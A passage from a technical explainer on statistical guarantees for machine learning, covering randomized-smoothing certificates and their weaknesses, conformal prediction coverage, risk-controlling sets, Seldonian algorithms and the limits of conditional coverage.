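The sudden drops to zero occur because even a unanimous vote can certify only a limited radius. No classifier has the best figure in every column. A developer who wants a radius of 3.0 has to accept a classifier that labels only 44% of unaltered pictures correctly.

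The certificate also covers only changes that are small in the distance it uses. Brightening every value of a 224-by-224 picture by one level out of 255 moves the picture a distance of about 1.52, three times the radius of 0.5 in the headline result. The classifier would very likely give the brighter picture the same label, but a certificate with that radius doesn't cover it. Rotating or cropping a picture can move it much further.

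The certificate is about g, but deployed systems run PREDICT instead, which labels a number of noisy copies of the input and compares the votes for the two most common labels. PREDICT returns the winner if a statistical test finds that the lead is unlikely to be due to chance, and abstains otherwise. The probability that it returns a label other than g(x) is at most its own δ. With 100 noisy copies and δ = 0.001, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, while a certificate took 110 seconds.

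PREDICT draws new noise each time it runs, so its error probability applies to every run, whereas the certificate's error probability applies only once, when CERTIFY issues the certificate. For a perturbed copy of a certified picture, the probability that PREDICT returns a label other than the certified one is at most the sum of these two error probabilities, or 0.2% if both are 0.1%.

An attacker may succeed without causing a wrong label, because a perturbation inside the certified radius can bring the vote close enough to a tie that PREDICT abstains. With 100 noisy copies and only two labels in contention, PREDICT returns a label only if the vote is at least 67 to 33. In the earlier example with p = 99% and σ = 0.5, a perturbation of length 1.0 can cut the winning label's share to 62.8%, and PREDICT would then abstain nearly four times in five. The certificate would still be true, because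 g would still return the same label.

Abstention was much rarer on unaltered pictures, at 12% with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. Whether it matters depends on the system, since a photo archive can leave a picture unlabelled but a car must still act when it gets no answer about a road sign. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winning label keeps a clear lead. In the same example, the winning label keeps at least 80% of the votes for any perturbation shorter than about 0.74, so PREDICT would almost always return an answer.

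### The quality of the random numbers

The theorem requires normally distributed noise with the stated σ, and engineers who add the noise themselves usually assume that their software supplies it. If a faulty program produced noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 when the engineer had asked for 0.5, CERTIFY would count votes on pictures with too little noise. It would then multiply Φ⁻¹(p) by 0.5 instead of 0.25, so every radius would be twice as large as the evidence supports, and taking more samples would not reveal the mistake.

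*Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) shows that an attacker could cause such errors on purpose. Computers usually produce normal noise by converting evenly distributed whole numbers from a generator. Some of the bits in each number determine a slice of the bell curve, another determines the sign, and the rest determine the position within the slice. Changing one bit in every 64 inside the generator can therefore distort the shape of the noise. In the paper's experiments, such tampering made the certified robustness wrong by a factor of up to 81. The standard randomness tests from NIST, the US standards agency, did not detect it at their default settings.

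The noise also has to be unpredictable to whoever chooses the picture. Many programs start their random number generator from a fixed number, or seed, so that they can reproduce a result. An attacker who knows the seed knows which noise CERTIFY will add, and can look for a picture on which that noise gives a misleading vote. The guarantee for every x assumes that the computer draws the noise after someone has chosen x. A developer can restore this order by drawing a new secret seed once the picture has arrived.

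### Replacing the noise samples with a trained network

Certifying one picture takes 110 seconds on the graphics processor that Cohen and colleagues used, which is far too slow for a robot or a car. At that rate, 50,000 ImageNet pictures take more than 1,500 hours. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) avoids drawing noise for each new picture by training a second network, the surrogate, to predict how f would vote. The method is much faster, but the probability in its guarantee refers to a different draw.

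The developer records how f votes on 10,000 noisy copies of each training picture, and the surrogate learns to predict these vote shares from the clean picture. Its prediction for the top label may be too high, so the developer calibrates it on M further pictures. For each of these, the developer draws noisy copies and calculates a lower bound on the true vote share of the surrogate's chosen label, with error probability β. Subtracting this bound from the surrogate's prediction gives the amount by which the prediction might be too high. The developer sorts the M differences and uses the one in position (M + 1)(1 − γ), rounded up, as a safety offset, or zero if that difference is negative. Here γ is a second tolerated failure probability. This is conformal calibration applied to vote shares instead of labels.

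For a new picture, the surrogate runs once and predicts a top vote share s. The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(s − offset) if s − offset is above one half. In the main experiments, β is 0.1% and γ is 24.9%. With the 1,000 calibration pictures used for CIFAR-10, the offset is the 752nd smallest difference.

Park and colleagues prove that s minus the offset is at most the true top vote share with probability at least 1 − β − γ. This probability is joint, taken over the calibration pictures, their noise and the new picture together, whereas CERTIFY's guarantee is per-input. Once the developer has fixed the surrogate and the offset, no randomness remains for a given picture, so RRISE either overstates that picture's vote share every time or never does. CERTIFY draws fresh noise on each run, and every picture has at least a 99.9% chance of avoiding a false certificate.

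The change matters most when an attacker chooses the pictures, because the guarantee is only an average over pictures from the calibration source. An attacker who finds a kind of picture for which the surrogate is overconfident can use it repeatedly without contradicting the guarantee. The guarantee also averages over pictures that get no certificate. Suppose the total failure probability is 25% and half of all pictures receive a positive radius. If all the failures were among those pictures, up to half of the certificates could be false.

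Another gap is that RRISE certifies g but deploys the surrogate. When the radius is positive and the bound is correct, the surrogate and g give x the same label, and g keeps that label for every picture within the radius. But the proof doesn't rule out the surrogate giving a different label to a perturbed picture within the radius. The surrogate is an ordinary neural network and may have the weakness that smoothing was meant to remove. The calibration doesn't rule this out either, because the attacker's picture doesn't come from the calibration source.

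The headline comparison uses a failure level of 25% for both RRISE and ordinary smoothing, compared with 0.1% in the original work. Stricter levels require much larger offsets, according to the paper's own tests on four collections of small pictures:

| Total failure level | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
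| 5% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 1% | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

A predicted vote share can't exceed 1, so an offset of 0.5 or more rules out every certificate. At the 1% level, RRISE can't certify any picture in CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, its largest radius at that level is about 0.06, while ordinary smoothing with 10,000 unanimous votes would give about 0.83. The difference arises because ordinary smoothing can reduce δ by adding noisy copies or accepting a slightly smaller radius, but RRISE has to cover the surrogate's largest errors on all but 1% of pictures.

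Park and colleagues report that RRISE comes within 0.84 percentage points of the certified accuracy of ordinary smoothing. But their tables give the same certified accuracy at every failure level, including 33.91% on CIFAR-100 at the 1% level, where no certificate is possible and the accuracy should be zero by the paper's own definition. The column may count correct labels without checking for a positive radius, in which case the 0.84-point figure is weak evidence about certificates.

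The saving in computation is clearer, because RRISE replaces 10,000 runs of the base classifier with one run of the surrogate. After roughly 50,000 to 100,000 pictures, this saves as much computation as the preparation used. RRISE is therefore a reasonable way to estimate robustness across a stream of ordinary pictures that nobody is trying to manipulate.

Methods that only reduce the number of noisy copies can keep the per-input guarantee if they account for how they decide when to stop. One method in the same comparison draws copies in batches and stops when more would barely change the radius. It used about 7,300 copies per CIFAR-10 picture instead of 10,000. However, Park and colleagues calculated its radius with the ordinary binomial bound, which requires the number of trials to be fixed in advance. Because the votes determine when this method stops, the stated error probability does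 not strictly hold. A valid version needs a confidence sequence, which is a bound that stays correct at every possible stopping point.

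## Probability over the calibration or training data

Most AI systems depend on a sample of data, either to train the model or to set a threshold, and the sample the developer draws affects every later user. In conformal prediction, which RRISE uses to calculate its offset, we can work out exactly how much the results vary from one sample to the next.

### Split conformal prediction

The developer splits the labelled data into a part that trains the model and a calibration set of n examples that the model has never seen. The procedure, as Angelopoulos and Bates describe it, then has three steps:

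1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is higher the worse the label y fits the input x. For a classifier, a common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to y.
2. Calculate the score of the true label for each calibration example and sort the n scores. The threshold q is the score in position k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
3. For a new input, output the set of all labels with a score of at most q.

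With 100 calibration examples and α = 10%, q is the 91st smallest score. If q is 0.85, the set contains every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%. For a photograph where the model gives 70% to fox squirrel, 20% to marmot and 10% to mink, the set contains fox squirrel and marmot. For a numerical prediction, the score can be the distance between the predicted and actual values. In the admissions example, a predicted grade average of 3.2 and a threshold of 0.4 give a range from 2.8 to 3.6.

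The guarantee holds for any model, however bad. A poor model has high scores on the calibration set, so the threshold is high and the prediction sets are large.

### The proof from ranks

The proof is easiest to see with nine calibration examples and α = 10%. Here k is 9, so q is the highest calibration score. The set misses the true label only if the new example has a higher score than all nine. If the ten examples are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the probability of a miss is one in ten.

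The general proof works in the same way. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the new input's true label. The set contains the true label exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is at most q. If the examples are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the rank of Sₙ₊₁ among all n + 1 scores is equally likely to be any number from 1 to n + 1. The new score is at most the kth smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is k or lower. Therefore

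P_{S,X}[the set contains the true label] = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Rounding k up raises the probability above the target by less than 1/(n + 1). For 100 calibration examples, the probability is 91/101, or 90.1%. If some scores can be equal, the probability is still at least 1 − α.

The developer has to choose the score before looking at the calibration data. If the developer tries several scores and keeps the one that gives the smallest sets on the calibration examples, the choice depends on those examples but not on the new one, so the ranks are no longer equally likely.

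The result is a joint probability because the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks only before anyone has seen the other scores. If all nine calibration examples happen to be easy, their highest score is low, and a new example's score will exceed it more than one time in ten.

### Coverage after the calibration set is fixed

Once the developer has a calibration set, the threshold is fixed, and the prediction set contains the true label for a fixed share, C, of new inputs. C is the sample-conditional coverage. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call it training-conditional coverage, although the calibration set is used to set the threshold, not to train the model.

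To find how C varies between calibration sets, replace each score by its percentile, meaning the share of all inputs with a lower score. If scores vary continuously, the percentile of a randomly drawn example is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The coverage C is the percentile of the kth smallest calibration score. It is below some value c exactly when at least k of the n percentiles are below c, so

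P_S[C < c] = P[at least k successes in n independent trials, each with probability c].

This is the Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. Its mean is k/(n + 1), which agrees with the proof from ranks, and its standard deviation is roughly √(α(1 − α)/n). The distribution doesn't depend on the model or the type of data. At a 90% target, 100 calibration examples give Beta(91, 10) and 1,000 give Beta(901, 100).

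| Calibration examples | Threshold | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Sets with coverage below 90% | Coverage that 95% of sets reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91st score | 90.1% | 2.96 points | 45.1% | 84.8% |
| 1,000 | 901st score | 90.0% | 0.95 points | 48.5% | 88.4% |
| 10,000 | 9,001st score | 90.0% | 0.30 points | 49.5% | 89.5% |

Nearly half of all calibration sets, whatever their size, give less than the advertised coverage, but the shortfall shrinks as the sets get larger. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes, because coverage for a 90% target is then typically between 88% and 92%.

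With 100 examples, about one calibration set in 18 gives coverage below 85%. A developer with such a calibration set who serves 10,000 users should expect more than 1,500 of them to get a prediction set without the right label, instead of the roughly 1,000 expected at 90% coverage. Serving more users doesn't help, because they all get the same threshold. Before calibration, the number of failures among 10,000 users has a standard deviation of about 297, compared with 30 if failures occurred independently at a known rate of 10%.

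The developer can't recognize an unlucky calibration set by looking at it. By construction, 91 of the 100 calibration scores are at or below the threshold, so coverage on the calibration set is always 91%. Measuring C requires fresh labelled examples. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest testing an implementation by splitting the available data at random many times and averaging the coverage over the splits. An average close to 90% is good evidence that the code is correct, but weak evidence about the coverage of the one threshold the developer deploys.

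### Recht's objection

In early 2024 Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, criticized conformal prediction in a series of blog posts. Jessica Hullman's *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* (2024) summarizes his argument that a guarantee averaged over calibration sets and inputs is often not very useful to someone with one calibration set and one input, and that high confidence that a specific interval is likely to contain the truth generally requires a very large calibration set. In a passage quoted in the discussion below her post, Recht criticizes conformal guarantees for "conflating the probability the algorithm is correct with the probability the prediction is correct".

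Recht also complained that researchers care more about whether a guarantee holds than about whether the intervals are useful. He noted that two data points are enough for 95% coverage. In the split procedure, k is then 3 × 0.95 rounded up, which is 3. Since there are only two scores, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible answer, so the guarantee holds but is useless.

jjcherian wrote the blog post containing the admissions example in reply, and accepts much of this. The post compares conformal prediction with a sensible choice made without the theory, taking the 90th of 100 calibration scores as the threshold instead of the 91st. The average coverage is then 90/101, or 89.1%. The conformal correction therefore raises average coverage by one percentage point, while the standard deviation of coverage between calibration sets is about three points. The correction shrinks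 as 1/n and the variation only as 1/√n, so with enough data the correction hardly matters.

The post concludes that split conformal prediction "debiases" the coverage of an estimated threshold, and that most of the practical benefit comes from choosing a good score and holding out data. It finds the exact guarantee most valuable for extreme targets and small calibration sets. At a 99% target with 100 examples, the uncorrected threshold fails on 2.0% of inputs on average, twice the intended rate, and the corrected threshold fails on 1.0%. Even with the correction, one calibration set in 20 gives a failure rate of 2.95% or more, so the correction doesn't answer Recht's objection.

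Recht is right about the joint guarantee, but the Beta distribution also lets the admissions officer make a two-level claim about the same threshold. If she has 1,000 student records, she can say with 95% confidence that her ranges contain the true grade average for at least 88.4% of applicants from the same source. *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024) lists it as a misconception that conformal prediction can only provide coverage averaged over calibration sets.

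Hullman agrees with Recht about the limitations but does not think they settle whether the sets are useful. A doctor who sees several possible diagnoses may consider one that she would have overlooked, and she can see from the size of the set how uncertain the model is. A coverage guarantee cannot show whether this improves her decisions, so that has to be tested empirically.

### Setting the threshold for a two-level guarantee

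The officer might want 90% coverage at 95% confidence, and not 88.4%. She can get it by using a higher threshold. Vovk (2012) analysed conformal prediction in this way in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, and the resulting sets are tolerance regions. The requirement is

P_S[C ≥ 1 − ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

By the formula for P_S[C < c], this holds if the probability of n − k or fewer failures in n trials, each failing with probability ε, is at most δ. The officer chooses the smallest such k. This is the same calculation as the exact binomial bound for a filter test, with a calibration score above the threshold counted as a failure.

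The table gives the thresholds for ε = 10% and δ = 5%. The last column shows how much wider the officer's ranges are than with the ordinary conformal threshold, if the model's errors are normally distributed.

| Calibration examples | Ordinary threshold | Two-level threshold | Average coverage | Extra width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91st score | 96th score | 95.0% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 901st score | 916th score | 91.5% | 5% |
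| 10,000 | 9,001st score | 9,050th score | 90.5% | 1.5% |

With 1,000 examples or more, the stronger guarantee requires only a slightly higher threshold, but with few examples it may be unavailable. For ε = 10%, even the highest calibration score works as a threshold only if 0.9^n is at most 5%, which requires at least 29 examples, compared with nine for the joint guarantee. For ε = 0.1%, the stronger guarantee requires at least 2,995 examples, the same number of clean trials a filter test needs.

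Simpler formulas give weaker bounds but apply more widely. Duchi (2025), in *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, restates a result of Vovk's for the uncorrected threshold, such as the 900th of 1,000 scores. With probability at least 1 − e^(−2nγ²) over the calibration set, coverage is at least 1 − α − γ. The reason is that a share 1 − α − γ of all inputs scores below some value t. Coverage can be below 1 − α − γ only if the threshold is below t, in which case at least a share 1 − α of the calibration scores is also below t. That share exceeds its expected value by at least γ. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from its expected value, the probability of this is at most e^(−2nγ²).

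Vovk's formula gives the same γ for every tolerated failure rate, so it is weak when that rate is small. Duchi derives a bound in which γ is roughly proportional to √(α(1 − α)/n). The table compares the failure rates each method can rule out with 1,000 calibration examples at 95% confidence.

| Target failure rate | Vovk's formula | Duchi's formula | Exact calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.9% | 12.8% | 11.7% |
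| 1% | 4.9% | 2.3% | 1.7% |

A developer with a single threshold for all inputs should use the exact Beta calculation. Duchi's methods are useful when the threshold varies with the input, because the Beta formula no longer applies. If the threshold depends on d features, the possible shortfall is roughly proportional to √(d log(n)/n), and Duchi shows that no method of this type can do much better in general.

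Duchi also points out that full conformal prediction can't give a sample-conditional guarantee of this kind. This method repeats the calculation with each possible label for the new input, so it doesn't need a separate calibration set. It uses the data more efficiently, but its guarantee is only an average over samples.

### Other kinds of loss

For some tasks, whether a set contains the right label is too simple a measure of error. If a model marks the pixels of a tumour in a scan, doctors care about the share of tumour pixels that it misses. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) extends the two-level guarantee to any loss that has a known maximum and never increases as the set grows.

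The developer starts with the largest possible set and shrinks it step by step. At each step, the developer calculates an upper bound on the average loss with confidence 1 − δ, and stops before the bound exceeds ε. The developer doesn't have to divide δ by the number of steps, even though every step uses the same data, because the loss rises steadily as the set shrinks. The true loss therefore reaches ε at one size, and the procedure can go past that size only if the bound there is false, which has probability at most δ.

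How far the observed average loss must be below ε depends on the bound. For 1,000 examples, ε = 10% and δ = 5%, a bound from Hoeffding's inequality requires an observed average loss of about 6.1% or less. If every loss is either 0 or 1, the exact binomial bound allows 84 failures, or 8.4%, and the method gives the same threshold as a tolerance region. Bates and colleagues also describe tighter bounds for losses between 0 and 1.

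In some systems, the loss doesn't consistently rise or fall as the settings increase. A filter might have one threshold for blocking a request and another for sending it to a human reviewer, and raising both might increase or decrease the share of mistakes. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) assigns each combination of settings the hypothesis that its loss is above ε. The developer tests these hypotheses on the calibration data and keeps the combinations whose hypotheses are rejected. With probability at least 1 − δ, every combination kept has a loss of at most ε, so the developer can choose the one that performs best.

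The calculation now has to account for the number of combinations. With 20 combinations and 1,000 examples, dividing δ by 20 lowers the number of failures allowed for each combination from 84 to 73. A developer can avoid the division by fixing an order in advance, usually from the most cautious settings to the least, then testing each combination at the full δ and stopping at the first that doesn't pass. But if the order is badly chosen, the search stops before it reaches settings that would have passed.

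### Seldonian algorithms

Conformal methods adjust a model that someone has already trained. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, build a similar guarantee into training. They call algorithms of this type Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user defines a function g that is positive whenever a trained system behaves unacceptably. For a filter, g could be the miss rate minus 0.1%. The algorithm a takes a data set D and has to satisfy

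P_D[g(a(D)) ≤ 0] ≥ 1 − δ.

A typical Seldonian algorithm splits D into two parts. It trains a candidate on one part, by any method. It then runs a safety test, which uses the held-out part to calculate an upper bound on g for the candidate with confidence 1 − δ. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it returns "no solution found".

The proof is short because the candidate is already fixed when the safety test begins. If the candidate is unacceptable, the test passes it only when the bound is false, and the probability of that is at most δ. Blumer and colleagues' rectangle proof had to use the shape of the rule being learned, but this proof requires no theory of training and applies equally to a large neural network.

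In one application, Thomas and colleagues predicted students' grade averages from entrance exam scores while limiting the difference in average error between men and women. In another, they adjusted the insulin doses of simulated diabetes patients while limiting dangerously low blood sugar. Some of their safety tests assume that a sample average is approximately normally distributed. They call algorithms that use these tests "quasi-Seldonian" because the stated δ is then only approximate.

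The 1 − δ covers all runs of the algorithm, including those that return "no solution found", which counts as acceptable by definition, so it doesn't give the share of returned systems that are acceptable. Suppose a training method always produces filters with a miss rate slightly above the 0.1% limit. With δ = 5%, the algorithm returns "no solution found" in about 95% of runs and a filter in the other 5%. It meets its guarantee even though every filter it returns is unacceptable.

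An algorithm that always returned "no solution found" would also meet the guarantee, so a developer needs to know how often an algorithm accepts good candidates. A filter that misses 0.05% of harmful requests misses half as many as a 0.1% limit allows, but it has only a 22% chance of passing a safety test that requires it to stop all 3,000 requests. With 30,000 held-out requests, the test can allow up to 20 misses, and the same filter passes about 92% of the time. Holding out more requests leaves fewer for training, which may make the candidate worse.

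### Reusing the held-out data

A developer whose algorithm returns "no solution found" will usually change something and try again. If each new candidate is tested on the same held-out data, the original δ no longer applies, as with the twenty versions of a filter. Suppose that every candidate misses slightly more than 0.1% of harmful requests and that their misses are unrelated. If twenty candidates are tested on 3,000 requests, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

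The problem is much worse if the developer uses the requests that got through to change the filter. A filter with a miss rate of 0.5% would miss about 15 of the 3,000. If the developer adds those 15 to a list of blocked requests and tests the filter on the same requests again, it has no misses. The formula then gives an upper bound of 0.1%, although the true miss rate is still close to 0.5%. A bound computed this way is false nearly every time instead of one time in twenty.

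The usual correction, dividing δ by the number of candidates, works if the developer prepares all of them before the first test. It also works for a fixed maximum number of attempts if each test reveals only whether the candidate passed and the developer stops at the first pass. Before each new attempt, the developer then learns only that the last candidate failed, so the sequence of candidates is the same as if the developer had written it down in advance. The correction doesn't work if the developer sees which requests got through, because the number of possible next candidates is then enormous.

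A developer who wants to study the failures needs fresh held-out data for each attempt. Each new test is still another chance for an unacceptable candidate to pass, so δ has to cover all the attempts together. If the number of attempts isn't known in advance, the developer can allow the jth attempt an error probability of δ/(j(j + 1)). These probabilities add up to at most δ, however many attempts there are. For a miss rate of 0.1% and a total δ of 5%, the first attempt needs 3,688 requests without a miss, and the tenth needs 7,693 new ones without a miss.

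*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to use one held-out set many times. The developer never sees the held-out data and instead uses a program to check how well a candidate performs. If the candidate's results on the training data and the held-out data differ by more than a slightly random threshold, the program returns the held-out result with added noise. Otherwise, it returns the training result. Each answer reveals very little about individual held-out examples, so a candidate designed in response to earlier answers can't closely fit those examples. The held-out set has to be large enough that the noise doesn't hide the differences the developer cares about, which makes the method hard to use for miss rates as low as 0.1%.

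## An average over inputs and a promise about each input

A developer can know a threshold's sample-conditional coverage exactly and still not know how the failures are spread among users. In the table of 20 samples and 20 users, one user was unsafe under every calibration, even though the average was 95%. Ruling this out requires a guarantee about each input, or at least about each group of inputs.

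### Marginal and conditional coverage

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, use the example of a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The input X is the patient's age, family history and symptoms, Y is the actual change, and C(X) is the range that the doctor gives. The method calculates this range from a sample S of earlier patients. Marginal coverage at level 1 − α means that

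P_{S,X,Y}[Y is in C(X)] ≥ 1 − α,

and conditional coverage means that

for almost every x: P_{S,Y}[Y is in C(x), given X = x] ≥ 1 − α.

"Almost every" allows exceptions with a total probability of zero. Both definitions are distribution-free, meaning the inequality must hold for any distribution of patients and outcomes.

Suppose α is 5% and the doctor tells a patient to expect a fall of 10 to 15 mmHg. Under marginal coverage, 95% of such predictions are correct on average over all the patients who might come to the clinic. Barber and colleagues point out that these predictions could still be wrong for every patient under 25. If 4% of patients are under 25, the doctor can still reach 95% overall by being right for 99% of the others. Conditional coverage rules this out because it requires 95% accuracy at each age and for each combination of history and symptoms.

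Conditional coverage still averages over samples of earlier patients. It can therefore hold even when one row in the table of samples and users is all failures, so that every user gets a wrong result if that sample is drawn.

### Why no method can promise it for every input

Split conformal prediction achieves marginal coverage without any assumptions about the distribution, but any method that achieves conditional coverage without such assumptions must give ranges of infinite expected length at almost every x that is not an atom. Barber and colleagues restate this result, which comes from Vovk and from Lei and Wasserman. An atom is a single value of x that has positive probability, such as "female, aged 30 to 39" when the clinic records nothing else. If the clinic records measurements on a continuous scale, no two patients are exactly alike and there are no atoms.

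To see why, suppose the method has data on 1,000 earlier patients. Suppose also that one person in ten million has feature values very close to the new patient's, and that the drug raises blood pressure by 50 mmHg for all of these people. Conditional coverage then requires the range for them to include a rise of 50 in at least 95% of samples. But a sample of 1,000 patients has about a 99.99% chance of including none of them, in which case the method gets the same data as it would if the drug had no such effect. So the range has to include a rise of 50 in at least 94.99% of samples even when the drug has no such effect.

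The same reasoning applies to a rise of 500 or 5 million, and the region can be as small as we like. So every number has at least a 95% chance of being in the range. The expected length of the range is the sum (strictly, the integral) of these chances over all numbers, so it is infinite.

If the outcome has known limits, the range is finite but just as useless, because it must cover at least 95% of the scale on average. By the same argument, a classifier with 1,000 labels and continuous inputs must return prediction sets that average at least 950 labels. One method that satisfies the definition ignores the patient and returns all possible outcomes 95% of the time and an empty range the other 5%.

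If the features take only a few values, the developer can get around the result by collecting enough examples of each. Otherwise, the developer can assume that similar patients have similar outcomes, which rules out the strange region. Methods that rely on such an assumption approach conditional coverage as the sample grows, but they don't guarantee it for any particular sample size. The assumption is also hard to check, since a sample that misses the strange region contains no sign of it. The difficulty extends beyond prediction sets. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating the mean or median outcome at a given x.

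### Every group above a certain size

A clinic might settle for less. Barber and colleagues consider a guarantee of 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a share ρ of patients, with no promise for smaller groups. (They write δ for this share, which has nothing to do with the error probability δ.)

Any method with high enough marginal coverage satisfies this. For example, a method with 99.5% marginal coverage gives an expected 50 wrong ranges among 10,000 patients. Even if all 50 errors fall in a group of 1,000 patients, 10% of the total, that group's failure rate is 5%. In general, a group's share of the population times its failure rate can't exceed the overall failure rate, so marginal coverage of 1 − αρ gives coverage of at least 1 − α in every group that makes up a share ρ or more of the population.

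The next table shows how much wider the range must be to protect smaller and smaller groups in this way at 95%. The extra width is relative to an ordinary 95% range and assumes normally distributed errors with the same spread for everyone. The last column gives the smallest number of calibration examples with which split conformal prediction produces a finite range.

| Smallest protected group | Marginal coverage needed | Extra width | Calibration examples |
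|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 95% | none | 19 |
| 50% of patients | 97.5% | 14% | 39 |
| 10% of patients | 99.5% | 43% | 199 |
| 1% of patients | 99.95% | 78% | 1,999 |
| 0.1% of patients | 99.995% | 107% | 19,999 |

Real models often make a few very large errors, which can make a 99.95% range many times as wide as a 95% range. The difference would be much smaller if the errors were normally distributed.

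If no single feature value has positive probability, the paper's main theorem shows that a method can't do better by finding the difficult groups and widening the range only for them. Let L(c) be the shortest average length that a range with marginal coverage c could have if someone knew the true distribution. For α = 5% and ρ = 10%, the ranges from any method with the group guarantee have an average length of at least 0.95 × L(99.5%). The factor of 0.95 allows for methods that deliberately return an empty range now and then, which can shorten the average slightly. With the normal errors in the table, returning empty ranges doesn't help, and 43% is the smallest possible increase in length.

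The theorem holds because "every group" includes even groups of patients with extreme outcomes. Patients whose outcomes are in the top or bottom 5% for people with their features make up 10% of all patients. The guarantee applies to groups defined by features, but if no two patients have exactly the same features, the features identify each patient. In any finite list of patients, however long, someone could then define the extreme group by listing its members' features, so the guarantee covers that group too. The method uses only a small sample from the list, which isn't enough to determine which features are on the list. Its range must therefore cover 95% of even the most extreme tenth of outcomes, which leaves at most 0.5% of all outcomes outside the range.

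### Groups named in advance

Nobody at the clinic needs a guarantee for an arbitrary list of dissimilar people. Useful methods exist for guarantees that cover only groups named in advance.

The simplest method is Mondrian conformal prediction, which divides the calibration data into groups that don't overlap, such as men under 25 and men from 25 to 35, and calculates a separate threshold for each. The rank-based proof applies within every group, so each has its own marginal guarantee. The developer can also collect extra examples from a rare group, because the proof only requires the new patient to be exchangeable with earlier patients in the same group.

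Each group now needs as much data as the whole population did before. At a 90% target, a group needs at least nine examples, and with 50 examples its coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about four percentage points. A two-level guarantee for all groups together also requires dividing δ among them. To state with 95% confidence that the filter's miss rate is at most 0.1% in each of 20 languages, a developer would need to test it on 5,989 harmful requests per language, or about 120,000 in total, without a miss. A single claim about the overall rate would take 2,995.

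People belong to many groups at once, but Mondrian prediction can't use overlapping groups. The developer could give every combination its own threshold, but ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 combinations. Barber and colleagues propose calculating a threshold for each sufficiently large named group that includes the new patient, then using the highest threshold. This works for any collection of groups, though the ranges may be very wide and the calculation may be impractical.

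How wide the ranges have to be depends on how complex the collection of groups is. The paper measures this by the largest number of points that the groups can separate in every possible way (the VC dimension). If this is small compared with the number of examples, the ranges are nearly as short as any of this kind could be. If it is more than about twice the number of examples, only the trivial solution works, at least for guarantees that hold for all exchangeable data. For groups of the form "everyone within a certain distance of this point", the VC dimension is one more than the number of features. A clinic that records 20 features therefore has a VC dimension of 21, which is small compared with thousands of patients. But a color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features. If we treat the pixel values as continuous, a developer with fewer than about 75,000 examples can only use the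 trivial solution to get a guarantee for every large enough group of "similar pictures".

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, start from another way of writing conditional coverage. Exact coverage at every x is equivalent to correct average coverage under every reweighting of the inputs, because a reweighting can put nearly all the weight close to one x. In symbols, with f as the weight:

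E[ f(X) × (1{Y is in C(X)} − (1 − α)) ] = 0 for every function f.

Here 1{…} is 1 when the range contains Y and 0 otherwise. The developer replaces "every function" with a chosen class of functions. If the class contains only constants, the result is marginal coverage. If it contains an indicator for each named group (1 for members, 0 for everyone else), the result is coverage within each group, even if the groups overlap. Functions that rise smoothly with age give coverage for a clinic whose patients are older than those in the calibration data.

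To achieve this, the method replaces the single threshold with one that depends on the input, built from the same functions. It fits the threshold by minimizing a loss that adds 1 − α for each unit a score is above the threshold and α for each unit a score is below it. Raising the threshold slightly for one group lowers the loss by 1 − α per unit for each member above it and raises the loss by α per unit for each member below it. These changes balance when a share α of the group is above the threshold, so the best fit has the right coverage in every group at once. The method includes the new patient in the fit by trying possible outcomes, so the new patient is exchangeable with the others and has the same chance of being covered.

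For any named group G, the coverage is at least 1 − α. If the scores vary continuously, it is also at most

1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × P[X is in G]).

The lower limit holds for any amount of data, and the upper limit shows how much data the developer needs to avoid unnecessarily large sets. With 20 groups, the smallest making up 5% of the population, 10,000 calibration examples keep the excess coverage below about four percentage points. With 1,000 examples, the formula allows 40 points, which is no constraint for a 90% target because coverage can exceed it by at most 10 points. The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets, like that of ordinary conformal prediction. Gibbs and colleagues found in simulations that coverage stayed close to the target from one set to the next, but they don't prove a two-level version.

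They tested the method by predicting violent crime rates in US communities. Ordinary conformal ranges had the intended 90% coverage overall, but not when communities were weighted by the share of residents in each of four racial groups. The new method reached the target under all four weightings. It fell short for communities with many older residents, because the chosen class guaranteed exact coverage only for the weightings by race. The method's estimate of that shortfall was close to the shortfall measured on test data.

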